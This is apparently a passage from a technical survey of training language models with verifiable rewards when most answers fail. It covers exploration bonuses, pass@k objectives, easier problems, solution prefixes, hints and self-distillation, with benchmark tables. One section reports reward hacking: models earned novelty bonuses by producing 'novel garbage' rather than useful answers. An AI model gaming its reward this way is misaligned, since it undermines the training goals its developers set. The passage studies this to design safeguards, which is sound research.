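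This plain bonus solved more training questions but did not consistently improve test scores. Song and colleagues think it sends the model back to wrong answers too often. Subtracting a constant such as 0.5 from the bonus worked better, because an answer then gets a penalty once the model has given it more than four times. They also tried penalizing an answer for each repetition within the current group, regardless of earlier counts. The table gives pass@1 and pass@32 at the end of training, in percent, averaged over four mathematics tests and three runs.

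| Model and training problems | GRPO | Count bonus minus a constant | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 21.5 / 39.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DAPO | 19.6 / 36.2 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, MATH | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, DAPO | 39.9 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 |

The repetition penalty seems to slow the loss of variety more than it adds new solutions. At each method's best checkpoint, pass@32 with the penalty was within half a percentage point of GRPO's in all four rows. By the end of training, it was 1.4 to 4.8 points higher, because GRPO's had fallen more.

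### Measuring how unusual a whole answer is

Random network distillation (RND) measures novelty with two small networks. The target network $f_T$ has random weights that never change, and the predictor $f_P$ learns to reproduce its output on the answers seen so far. For a prompt $q$ and an answer $o$, the prediction error is

$$\|f_P(q,o) - f_T(q,o)\|^2$$

The predictor's error is small for answers like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) use this error as the bonus in a method first called i-MENTOR and later IMAGINE. They scale the errors in each batch to between 0 and 0.5, give the bonus only to wrong answers and add it after computing the advantages. The bonus shrinks during training, reaching half its initial size at step 40.

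When trained on Countdown-4, a puzzle about making a target number from four given ones, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 38.7% accuracy with GRPO and 47.4% with the exploration bonus. Training with the bonus took 11% longer. On GSM8K, the bonus raised accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

Rewarding all wrong answers equally lowers $p$ on average, because penalizing them equally raises it, so the method can help only by rewarding unusual wrong answers more than common ones. It also doesn't seem to work mainly by replacing the missing signal in all-fail groups. Such groups are most common when groups are small, but the gain on Countdown-4 was smaller with groups of two (1.6 points) than with groups of five (8.7 points).

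Dai and colleagues get a measure of novelty from the model itself, so they need no extra networks. Their bonus for an answer of $T$ tokens is the average surprise per token, and they cap it at a fraction of the real reward $r$:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}), \qquad \tilde r = r + \omega\,\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

The weight $\omega$ falls during training, $\kappa$ sets the cap, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Surprising correct answers gain the most, and confident mistakes lose the most. If wrong answers earn 0, their cap is also 0 and they get no bonus, so the method needs a nonzero reward for failures, such as −1.

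With this bonus, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 50.6% on four mathematics tests, compared with 48.2% for GRPO. For PPO, the bonus was the disagreement among several output heads of the value model, which were trained on different samples of the data. Sixteen heads raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6%.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compare answers by the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They average the last layer's states over an answer to get a vector $h_i$, then subtract the group's mean vector. The bonus is

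$$b_i = h_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant and the sum runs over the group. The bonus is between 0 and 1 and is largest for answers that point in a direction few others share. If seven of eight answers have identical vectors and $\lambda$ is negligible, the odd one out gets 0.875 and each of the others gets about 0.02. Computing the hidden states made each training step take about 1.37 times as long.

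Tuyls and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH, GSM8K and a set of harder problems, and tested the version trained on the harder problems on AIME 2024. GRPO raised pass@1 but lowered pass@$k$ below the starting model's at large $k$. Adding the exploration bonus removed most or all of that loss but slightly lowered pass@$k$ at small $k$. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. A simpler method that gives more reward to unlikely correct answers did slightly better than the bonus on AIME up to about 64 attempts.

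The same measure can choose a varied subset from a large pool of answers, so that fewer need to be checked. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this more than halved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer on four of five tasks. But it can't supply a correct answer if the pool doesn't contain one.

### Paying for one success among several

Pass@k training scores a group of $k$ answers as a success if at least one is correct, so the model can try different approaches without losing reward for the failures. The expected reward is then pass@k itself, and its gradient is

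$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

With $k=8$, the factor in front of $\nabla_\theta p$ is about 7.9 at $p = 0.001$ and only 0.06 at $p = 0.5$. Training therefore concentrates on hard problems and stops narrowing the answers to problems the model solves fairly often. On a single problem, the expected gradient points in the same direction as it would without the factor, and a group of failures still scores 0.

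The trainer doesn't need a separate batch of $k$ answers for every score. If $c$ of $n$ rollouts are correct, the share of possible groups of $k$ that contain a success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With eight rollouts and $k=4$, the first correct answer raises the pass@k estimate from 0 to 0.50, while the fourth raises it only from 0.93 to 0.99. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) first forms groups by resampling the rollouts, then replaces the resampling with an exact formula for the advantages. It concludes that rewarding pass@k makes answers more varied and that the added variety improves single attempts.

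Best-of-N training rewards the highest score among $N$ answers, an objective that *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) calls max@K. When answers are marked only right or wrong, this is the same as pass@k, and the model needs at least one right answer to learn. With partial credit, it can also learn from failed answers. Best-of-N training failed on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. In experiments for POPE, a method that supplies part of a known solution, neither entropy bonuses nor pass@k objectives solved the hardest problems.

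### When the bonus takes over

As with partial credit, GRPO can turn a tiny bonus into a full-sized update when every answer in a group is wrong. Tuyls and colleagues give their bonus a weight of only 0.01, but if one wrong answer in such a group is unusual, it would still get the same advantage as a single correct answer among wrong ones. This may explain why adding the bonus to all-fail groups hurt performance in their experiments. They switched it off for those groups, so their method, like GRPO alone, provides no signal when every answer is wrong.

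Novelty bonuses can also reward nonsense. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that giving an RND bonus to every answer made training unstable, because a model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage". They therefore gave the bonus only to correct answers. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* also limits its bonus to correct answers, giving more credit to those that contain tokens to which a frozen reference model assigns low probability. This restriction prevents nonsense from earning a bonus, but the bonus cannot help until the model has found a correct answer.

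Even with this precaution, the bonus did not help when Punjwani and Goldblum added it directly to DAPO with a weight of 0.5. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, on five mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
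| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

The bonus slightly lowered both scores on all three models, although it increased the variety of answers. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B gave 9.4 different answers per problem with the bonus and 8.5 without it. The bonus also lowered performance on general tests of knowledge, logic and following instructions to below the starting model's. The training reward covers only mathematics, so it could not correct this decline.

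The last two rows show their remedy, which uses the bonus only to train a separate explorer model. The researchers keep the explorer's shortest correct solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions per round, and discard those with repetition loops. They train the final model, called the student, on these solutions with supervised fine-tuning and then with DAPO without the bonus. The explorer and student together use as many reinforcement-learning steps as plain DAPO.

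A bonus can overwhelm the real reward if it is too large or lasts too long. In a group of five answers with one correct, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of −0.5, so the largest bonus that Gao and colleagues allow would cancel the penalty. They found that much larger weights lowered accuracy. When Dai and colleagues held their bonus weight constant, the model's entropy kept fluctuating, and the average score was 48.2%, no better than without the bonus.

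An agent can also collect exploration bonuses without learning anything useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which the agent can inspect an alarm or watch labels that keep changing. If the task is long enough, every policy that maximizes a count-based bonus skips the inspection. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes it as an open question whether counts and prediction errors capture meaningful differences in a language model's reasoning.

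### Have bonuses found answers the model never gave?

Most of these experiments do not show whether exploration bonuses find the missing answers, because they report average scores and do not separately track the problems that the starting model always failed.

| Experiment | Is the bonus active when every answer is wrong? | Results for problems with no initial successes |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for 996 questions |
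| Gao and colleagues | Yes | Not reported |
| Dai and colleagues | Only if wrong answers earn a nonzero reward | Not reported |
| Tuyls and colleagues | No | Not reported |
| Punjwani and Goldblum | No | Not reported |

Some of the averages suggest that exploration bonuses may help. The model that Dai and colleagues used had a pass@16 of 8.4% on AIME 2024 before training. GRPO raised this to 41.9% without a bonus and 48.5% with one, a difference of about two problems. Gao and colleagues report a similar difference, with 12 of the 30 problems solved within 32 attempts with the bonus and 10 without it. The bonus may do little when accuracy is near zero. On an easier version of Countdown, their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, reached 0.3% accuracy after GRPO and 1.1% with the bonus.

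The separate explorers are the best evidence that exploration can extend what a model solves, since the student's pass@64 ended 8 to 16 percentage points above the starting model's. But the lowest bonus weight that Punjwani and Goldblum report is 0.25, so it is unclear how much the same cycle of filtering, fine-tuning and retraining would achieve with no bonus. Their explorers also trained with DAPO, which discards groups in which every attempt fails. A problem that the starting model never solved could therefore become solvable only through training on other problems.

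In the most direct test, Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 996 questions that it had failed 512 times each, so its chance of success on each could still have been as high as about 0.6%. With either the count bonus or the repetition penalty, the model solved more questions during training and gave more distinct answers than with GRPO. A question counted as solved if the model gave the correct final answer at least once, so some of the extra solutions may be lucky guesses. No method, including GRPO, meaningfully improved test scores.

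## Do easier problems, hints or demonstrations get a stuck model moving?

With exploration bonuses, the model must still find its first correct answer alone. Developers can instead raise $p$ directly by letting the model practice on easier problems or showing it part or all of a solution. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) compared easier problems with three changes to the training algorithm, on a task their starting model never solved.

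### A search task with no successes

The task is to find a path through a star graph, in which several branches run from a central node. The prompt lists which nodes are connected and names the center and the end of one branch. The model must write out the path between them, such as 4, 2, 7. The first step is the hardest because all the branches look alike at the center, so the model has to follow branches to their ends, or work back from the destination, to tell which one is right. The task needs no outside knowledge, and adding or lengthening branches makes it harder.

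Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five rollouts per problem. On graphs with three branches of length 3, the model started with a success rate of about 20%, and all four training methods in the table learned the task. On graphs with ten branches of length 10, the success rate stayed at zero with all four methods. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so this model was probably making mistakes along the branches as well as choosing the wrong ones.

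| Method | What it adds | What happened on the hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO (GRPO without division by the standard deviation) | Nothing | Every advantage was zero |
| VinePPO | Monte Carlo credit for each step | No continuation succeeded, so every credit was zero |
| Progress rewards | Credit for each step, based on a prover's continuations | No signal from the standard prover, and no learning with better ones |
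| Best-of-N training | Reward for at least one success among several answers | Very large penalties made the model repeat the same characters |

The two methods with step credits made each update about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained them for about five times as long. Best-of-N training also failed on graphs with five branches of length 5, which Dr. GRPO could learn. A strong KL penalty stopped the repetition but produced no successes.

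The progress-reward result is the most surprising because the researchers did restore a signal. They replaced the standard prover with two models that solved the hard graphs about 65% and 85% of the time. These provers gave nonzero step credits about 50% and 60% of the time, yet the model being trained still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the model being trained. A step that helps a capable prover may be useless to a model that cannot carry out the next one.

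Some of the credits may also have been noise. Suppose the prover succeeds 65% of the time both before and after a step, so the step should get no credit. If the trainer estimates each success rate from three continuations, the two estimates will still differ about two-thirds of the time, and the step will get a credit anyway.

### Which easier problems help

Prakash and Buvanesh got a stuck model to learn by mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal parts, without changing Dr. GRPO. They read the model's reasoning to see what it had learned.

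| Easier graphs in the mix | Does the model learn the hard graphs? | What the easier graphs teach |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of length 5 | Yes | Follow a branch to its end, go back and try the next |
| 2 branches of length 5 | No | Check two branches, then answer |
| 5 branches of length 2 | No | Look up the connection in the list, with no need to go back |
| All three kinds | Yes | Enough to solve every kind of graph in the mix |

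In both failures, the model learned a shortcut that earns full reward on the easier graphs. It never needs to check a third branch when there are only two, and it never needs to follow a long path or recover from a wrong turn when the branches have length 2. The average training reward leveled off at about 0.5 in both cases, because the model solved all of the easy half and none of the hard half.

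The prover trained only on graphs with five branches of length 5 solved about 65% of the hard graphs, which it had never seen. At that success rate, 88% of groups of five answers would contain both right and wrong ones, so ordinary training on the hard graphs could then improve the prover further.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing in every easier version of a task, since developers rarely know in advance which one teaches the right habits. Their last mix only partly supports this. The model learned despite the two unhelpful kinds of graph, but the mix also included the kind that had already worked on its own.

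The study covers one synthetic task and one small model. The researchers used the published code for VinePPO but wrote their own versions of progress rewards and best-of-N training because they had no official code for either. They also estimated the values for progress rewards from continuations, whereas the original method trains a network to predict them. The failures therefore don't show that these methods can never escape a zero-reward state.

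### Starting partway through a solution

Many hard problems have no easier version, but developers often have a worked solution. They can put the beginning of the solution, called a prefix, in the prompt and have the model finish it.

Suppose a problem has four difficult steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.1^4 = 0.0001$, so only one in 1,250 groups of eight answers contains a correct one. If the prompt supplies the first three steps, the probability rises to 0.1, and 57% of groups contain both correct and incorrect answers. Once the model gets the last step right 90% of the time, the developer can remove the third step from the prompt, then the second and the first as the model learns each one.

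| Steps in the prompt | Steps the model has already learned | $p$ | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.0001 | 0.08% |
| First three | None | 0.1 | 57% |
| First two | The last | 0.09 | 53% |
| First one | The last two | 0.081 | 49% |
| None | The last three | 0.073 | 45% |

When the model has learned all four steps, it solves the problem 66% of the time without help. Withdrawing the help matters because a model that has learned only the last step solves the original problem 0.09% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its groups are mixed.

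In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) choose the length of the prefix automatically. If the model fails on a problem, they add the first half of an expert's solution to the prompt, then lengthen this prefix if every new rollout fails and shorten it if every one succeeds. As the model improves, it needs shorter prefixes. They report that the method beat GRPO with about 75% less training computation.

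### What remains when the prefix is gone

In *POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration), Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains persist without a prefix. For each problem, they looked for the shortest of several prefixes from which the starting model succeeded at least once. Half of the training prompts included this prefix and half gave the problem alone. The update changed only the probabilities of tokens that the model wrote, so the model never directly imitated the prefix.

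The experiment used 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 on these problems after training, in percent. No prompt in this test contained a prefix.

| Training problems | Without prefixes | With prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6 / 32.9 | 15.5 / 42.5 |
| 256 hard and 256 easier | 8.2 / 23.8 | 14.3 / 38.9 |
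| 256 hard and 1,000 easier | 2.2 / 25.1 | 14.0 / 36.4 |

When the model trained on hard problems alone, prefixes raised pass@16 by almost 10 percentage points but pass@1 by only 2, so they mainly helped the model solve more of the problems at least occasionally.

The table also shows that ordinary GRPO made considerable progress on these problems. The starting model could already solve some of them occasionally, with a pass@1 of 0.57% and a pass@16 of 7.4% in the same test. At that rate, one pass through the 256 problems with eight rollouts each would produce about 12 correct answers, enough to begin learning. Prefixes would presumably matter more on problems with a much lower $p$, unless the model could not make use of them.

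These scores are on the training problems, so the model may have memorized some of the answers. New problems are a better test. On HMMT 2025, a difficult school competition, pass@1 was 29.1% before training, 31.0% after training on the hard problems alone and 37.8% after training that included prefixes. Adding 1,000 easier problems to the training set raised the scores after training to 37.0% without prefixes and 40.5% with them.

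Qu and colleagues point out that reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so practice with a fixed prefix may still help when the prefix is gone. A model that starts from a prefix may also practice the reasoning that leads up to it. Without the prefix, it then only has to reach some familiar point from which it can finish. In the four-step example, such practice would help very little, because the model never practices the first three steps.

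They tested this by telling the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the prefix. The model then solved more problems with the prefix and fewer without it. This supports their explanation and shows how easily a model can come to depend on help. A developer who measured success only on prompts with prefixes would have preferred the worse method.

### When easier problems get in the way

The results without prefixes seem to contradict Prakash and Buvanesh's advice. Adding 256 easier problems, which the starting model solved about 30% of the time, lowered pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 8.2%. Adding 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between problems, an effect Schaul and colleagues described.

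*POPE* tested for the effect more directly by training on one hard problem together with one easy one. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard problem considerably. A closely related one did much less harm, although the paper is inconsistent about whether it helped slightly or still slowed learning.

Some of the drop in the larger experiment may simply come from less practice on the hard problems. They made up only a fifth of the mix with 1,000 easier ones, so the model would practice each hard problem far less often in the same number of training steps. Prefixes removed most of the drop, possibly because they gave the model more successes to learn from each time a hard problem came up.

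The two studies may seem to conflict because all star graphs need the same search, whereas two competition problems may need entirely different ideas. An easier version of the same task is therefore a better choice than just any easier problem, but it still has to require the habits that the hard version needs.

### Hints that the model can do without

A hint can describe an approach instead of giving the first lines of a solution. Xia and colleagues train a second model, the hinter, to write such hints. Their method, HiLL, uses hints only when every rollout on a problem fails. The hinter receives the problem, one failed rollout and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The main model tries the problem eight times with each hint, and the trainer replaces the failed rollouts with the eight from the best hint.

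A hint that nearly solves the problem would produce successes but teach the model little. Xia and colleagues therefore measure how much each correct answer $y$ depends on the hint $h$:

$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, h) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

They call this hint reliance. It is near zero if the model would have been about as likely to write the answer without the hint. Let $p_h$ be the success probability with the hint and $\rho_c$ the average reliance of the correct answers. Then

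$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

The proof takes two steps. Removing the hint multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{-\rho(y)}$, so $p$ is $p_h$ times the average of $e^{-\rho(y)}$ over correct answers written with the hint. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at least $e^{-\rho_c}$.

The same inequality shows that a very effective hint must have high reliance. If a hint raises $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.1, then $\rho_c$ is at least $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, whatever the hint contains. Any reliance beyond this minimum comes from the hint changing which correct answers the model writes, and a better hint can avoid this excess.

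For long answers, the bound guarantees almost nothing. A difference of only 0.05 per token adds up to 50 over 1,000 tokens, and $e^{-50}$ is practically zero. In practice, Xia and colleagues divide reliance by the length of the answer. The result is a rough guide to which hints are useful, but the bound no longer applies. The hinter's reward is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by a factor that shrinks as this per-token reliance grows.

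The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, taken without hints. Xia and colleagues took the scores for the earlier methods from another paper that used the same training problems.

| Training method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Hints from an outside model | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| Hints that the model writes itself from reference solutions | 23.9% | 42.3% |
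| HiLL without the reliance factor | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The gains over GRPO, 2.7 and 3.1 percentage points, remain without hints. But each HiLL update takes about 3.8 times as long as a GRPO update on the smaller model and 2.6 times as long on the larger one. All the methods ran for 500 updates, so the comparison does not show what GRPO would have achieved in the same time.

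The reliance factor made the hints shorter and less detailed. For a problem about a moving line segment, the hint produced with the factor was to write the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate it. Without the factor, the hinter set up the coordinates and equations in 108 words. The model succeeded on 38% of its attempts with the longer hint and 13% with the shorter one.

Low reliance doesn't always mean a good hint, however. Another of the short hints is for a problem about finding the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The hint gives the result as "just above 25", and the correct answer is 25. HiLL rejects hints that leak the final answer, but it counted this one as valid even though it comes very close to doing so. A model could use it to guess the answer without learning any geometry.

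### Imitating complete solutions

The most direct remedy is supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions before reinforcement learning. It worked for Razin and colleagues even with 1% of the inputs. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report in a blog post that it also helped in the star-graph experiments, but warn that it biases later training toward the demonstrations.

A warm start can fail if the model cannot reproduce the solutions it sees. The *BREAD* study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning written by much stronger models. Accuracy on MATH fell from 49.4% to 42.6% with one set of solutions and to 40.8% with a more verbose set. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, it fell from 25.8% to 17.7% and 12.1%, respectively. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it imitated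 the long reasoning but could not finish it.

Qu and colleagues had similar trouble with a stronger model. Fine-tuning on full reference solutions left pass@1 on their hard problems at 2.0% and lowered it on AIME 2025 from 48.1% to 33.9%. They also tried fine-tuning on a solution prefix joined to a correct ending written by the model itself, which reached 5.1% on the hard problems. When they then applied reinforcement learning to this model, entropy stayed very low and the model solved fewer problems than it did with POPE. Imitation had made some correct answers more likely but left the model's attempts too similar to find others.

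Mixed-policy training avoids a separate imitation phase by putting demonstrations in the same group as the model's own rollouts. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method, LUFFY, in which each group contains one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 and seven rollouts by the model. If all seven fail, the average reward is 1/8. The demonstration then has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125, so the group still gives a signal. The demonstration's advantage shrinks as the model begins to succeed.

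The simplest version of this update multiplies the push on each demonstrated token by the model's probability of that token. Unfamiliar tokens, which the model most needs to learn, therefore get almost no push. Yan and colleagues found that entropy collapsed quickly because the model reinforced the parts of the demonstration that it already found likely. They replaced the probability $\pi$ with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$ in the objective, which changes the factor on the update from $\pi$ to

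$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

This raises the factor from 0.01 to 0.083 for a token with a probability of 1%, and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.14 for a token with a probability of 50%. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the factor is 1 for every token. Under LUFFY, a demonstrated token with a probability of one in a million has a factor of only about 0.00001, so a demonstration full of very unfamiliar tokens would teach the model little.

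LUFFY averaged 6.4 percentage points more than earlier RLVR methods on six mathematics tests. It could also train Llama-3.1-8B on problems of varying difficulty, while ordinary reinforcement learning worked only on a simplified set. But in a comparison that Xia and colleagues report, LUFFY lowered the average accuracy of a weak model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from 17.8% to 14.7%. They think DeepSeek-R1's solutions were too unlike what the small model would write. LUFFY also needs a stronger model that has already solved the problem, so it can't be used at the frontier unless people write the solutions. Qu and colleagues tried LUFFY with human-written solutions and could not get it to train stably.

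### The model as its own teacher

A failed program often comes with an error message, and a model may be able to see its mistake after reading the message. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn this into a training signal without asking a stronger model. After a rollout fails, their software adds the feedback $f$ to the prompt and recomputes the probabilities of the possible tokens at each point in the same rollout. The advantage of token $v$ at position $t$ is

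$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) gives a positive advantage to tokens that become more likely when the model is shown feedback, and a negative advantage to those that become less likely. In one example, a model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$ and then receives the feedback "Don't include n." The feedback makes the tokens that set the upper limit less likely, so the update mainly changes those. SDPO can learn from a group in which every rollout fails, because the advantages do not depend on a success.

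Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on nine programming questions, training on one at a time. Qwen3-8B had solved each question in fewer than 3% of sets of 64 attempts, so $p$ was below about 0.0005. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for a long conversation that showed the model its earlier feedback. After 321 attempts, SDPO also solved one question that neither alternative solved. The researchers had excluded questions that none of the three methods could solve, so these percentages overstate how often SDPO would succeed on very hard questions.

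The feedback could help without revealing the solution. On 78% of the hard questions in this experiment, the starting model never succeeded, even when it could read the feedback on its first attempt. Repeated small corrections still led to solutions on some of these questions.

This approach depends on a capable model and informative messages. SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was apparently too weak to use the feedback well. In the capital of Australia example, a model told only that Sydney is wrong might just switch to Melbourne. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from feedback on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. Self-distillation reached 26.3% with detailed feedback and 30.4% without it, and it did worse with feedback in all three runs.

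If a reference solution is available, the model can read that instead of an error message. *I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this only when every rollout on a problem fails. A slowly updated copy of the model reads the solution and supplies target probabilities for each token of the failed rollouts. If any rollout in a group succeeds, the trainer uses GRPO for the whole group. The model therefore imitates less as it improves and all-fail groups become rarer.

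The researchers wanted imitation to fade because matching the copy is not the same as answering correctly. The copy may be biased towards the wording of one reference solution when many others are valid, and it shares the model's errors. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions from four sciences in the SciKnowEval benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.7% |
| Self-distillation on every rollout | 65.7% |
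| Self-distillation on every wrong rollout | 66.0% |
| Self-distillation only in all-fail groups (I-SDPO) | 70.3% |

The ranking supports using imitation only where rewards give no signal, though it comes from one model and one benchmark. A weak baseline may explain much of the 13.6-point gain over GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues trained the same model on the same four subjects, and their tuned GRPO averaged 71.1%. They reported the best score from each five-hour run and may have split the questions differently, so the two GRPO results are not directly comparable.

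In biology, the share of all-fail groups under I-SDPO fell from about 22% at step 50 to about 3% at step 350. Self-distillation may have helped the model solve problems it had always failed, but GRPO also reduces this share as the model improves, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues give no matching figures for GRPO.
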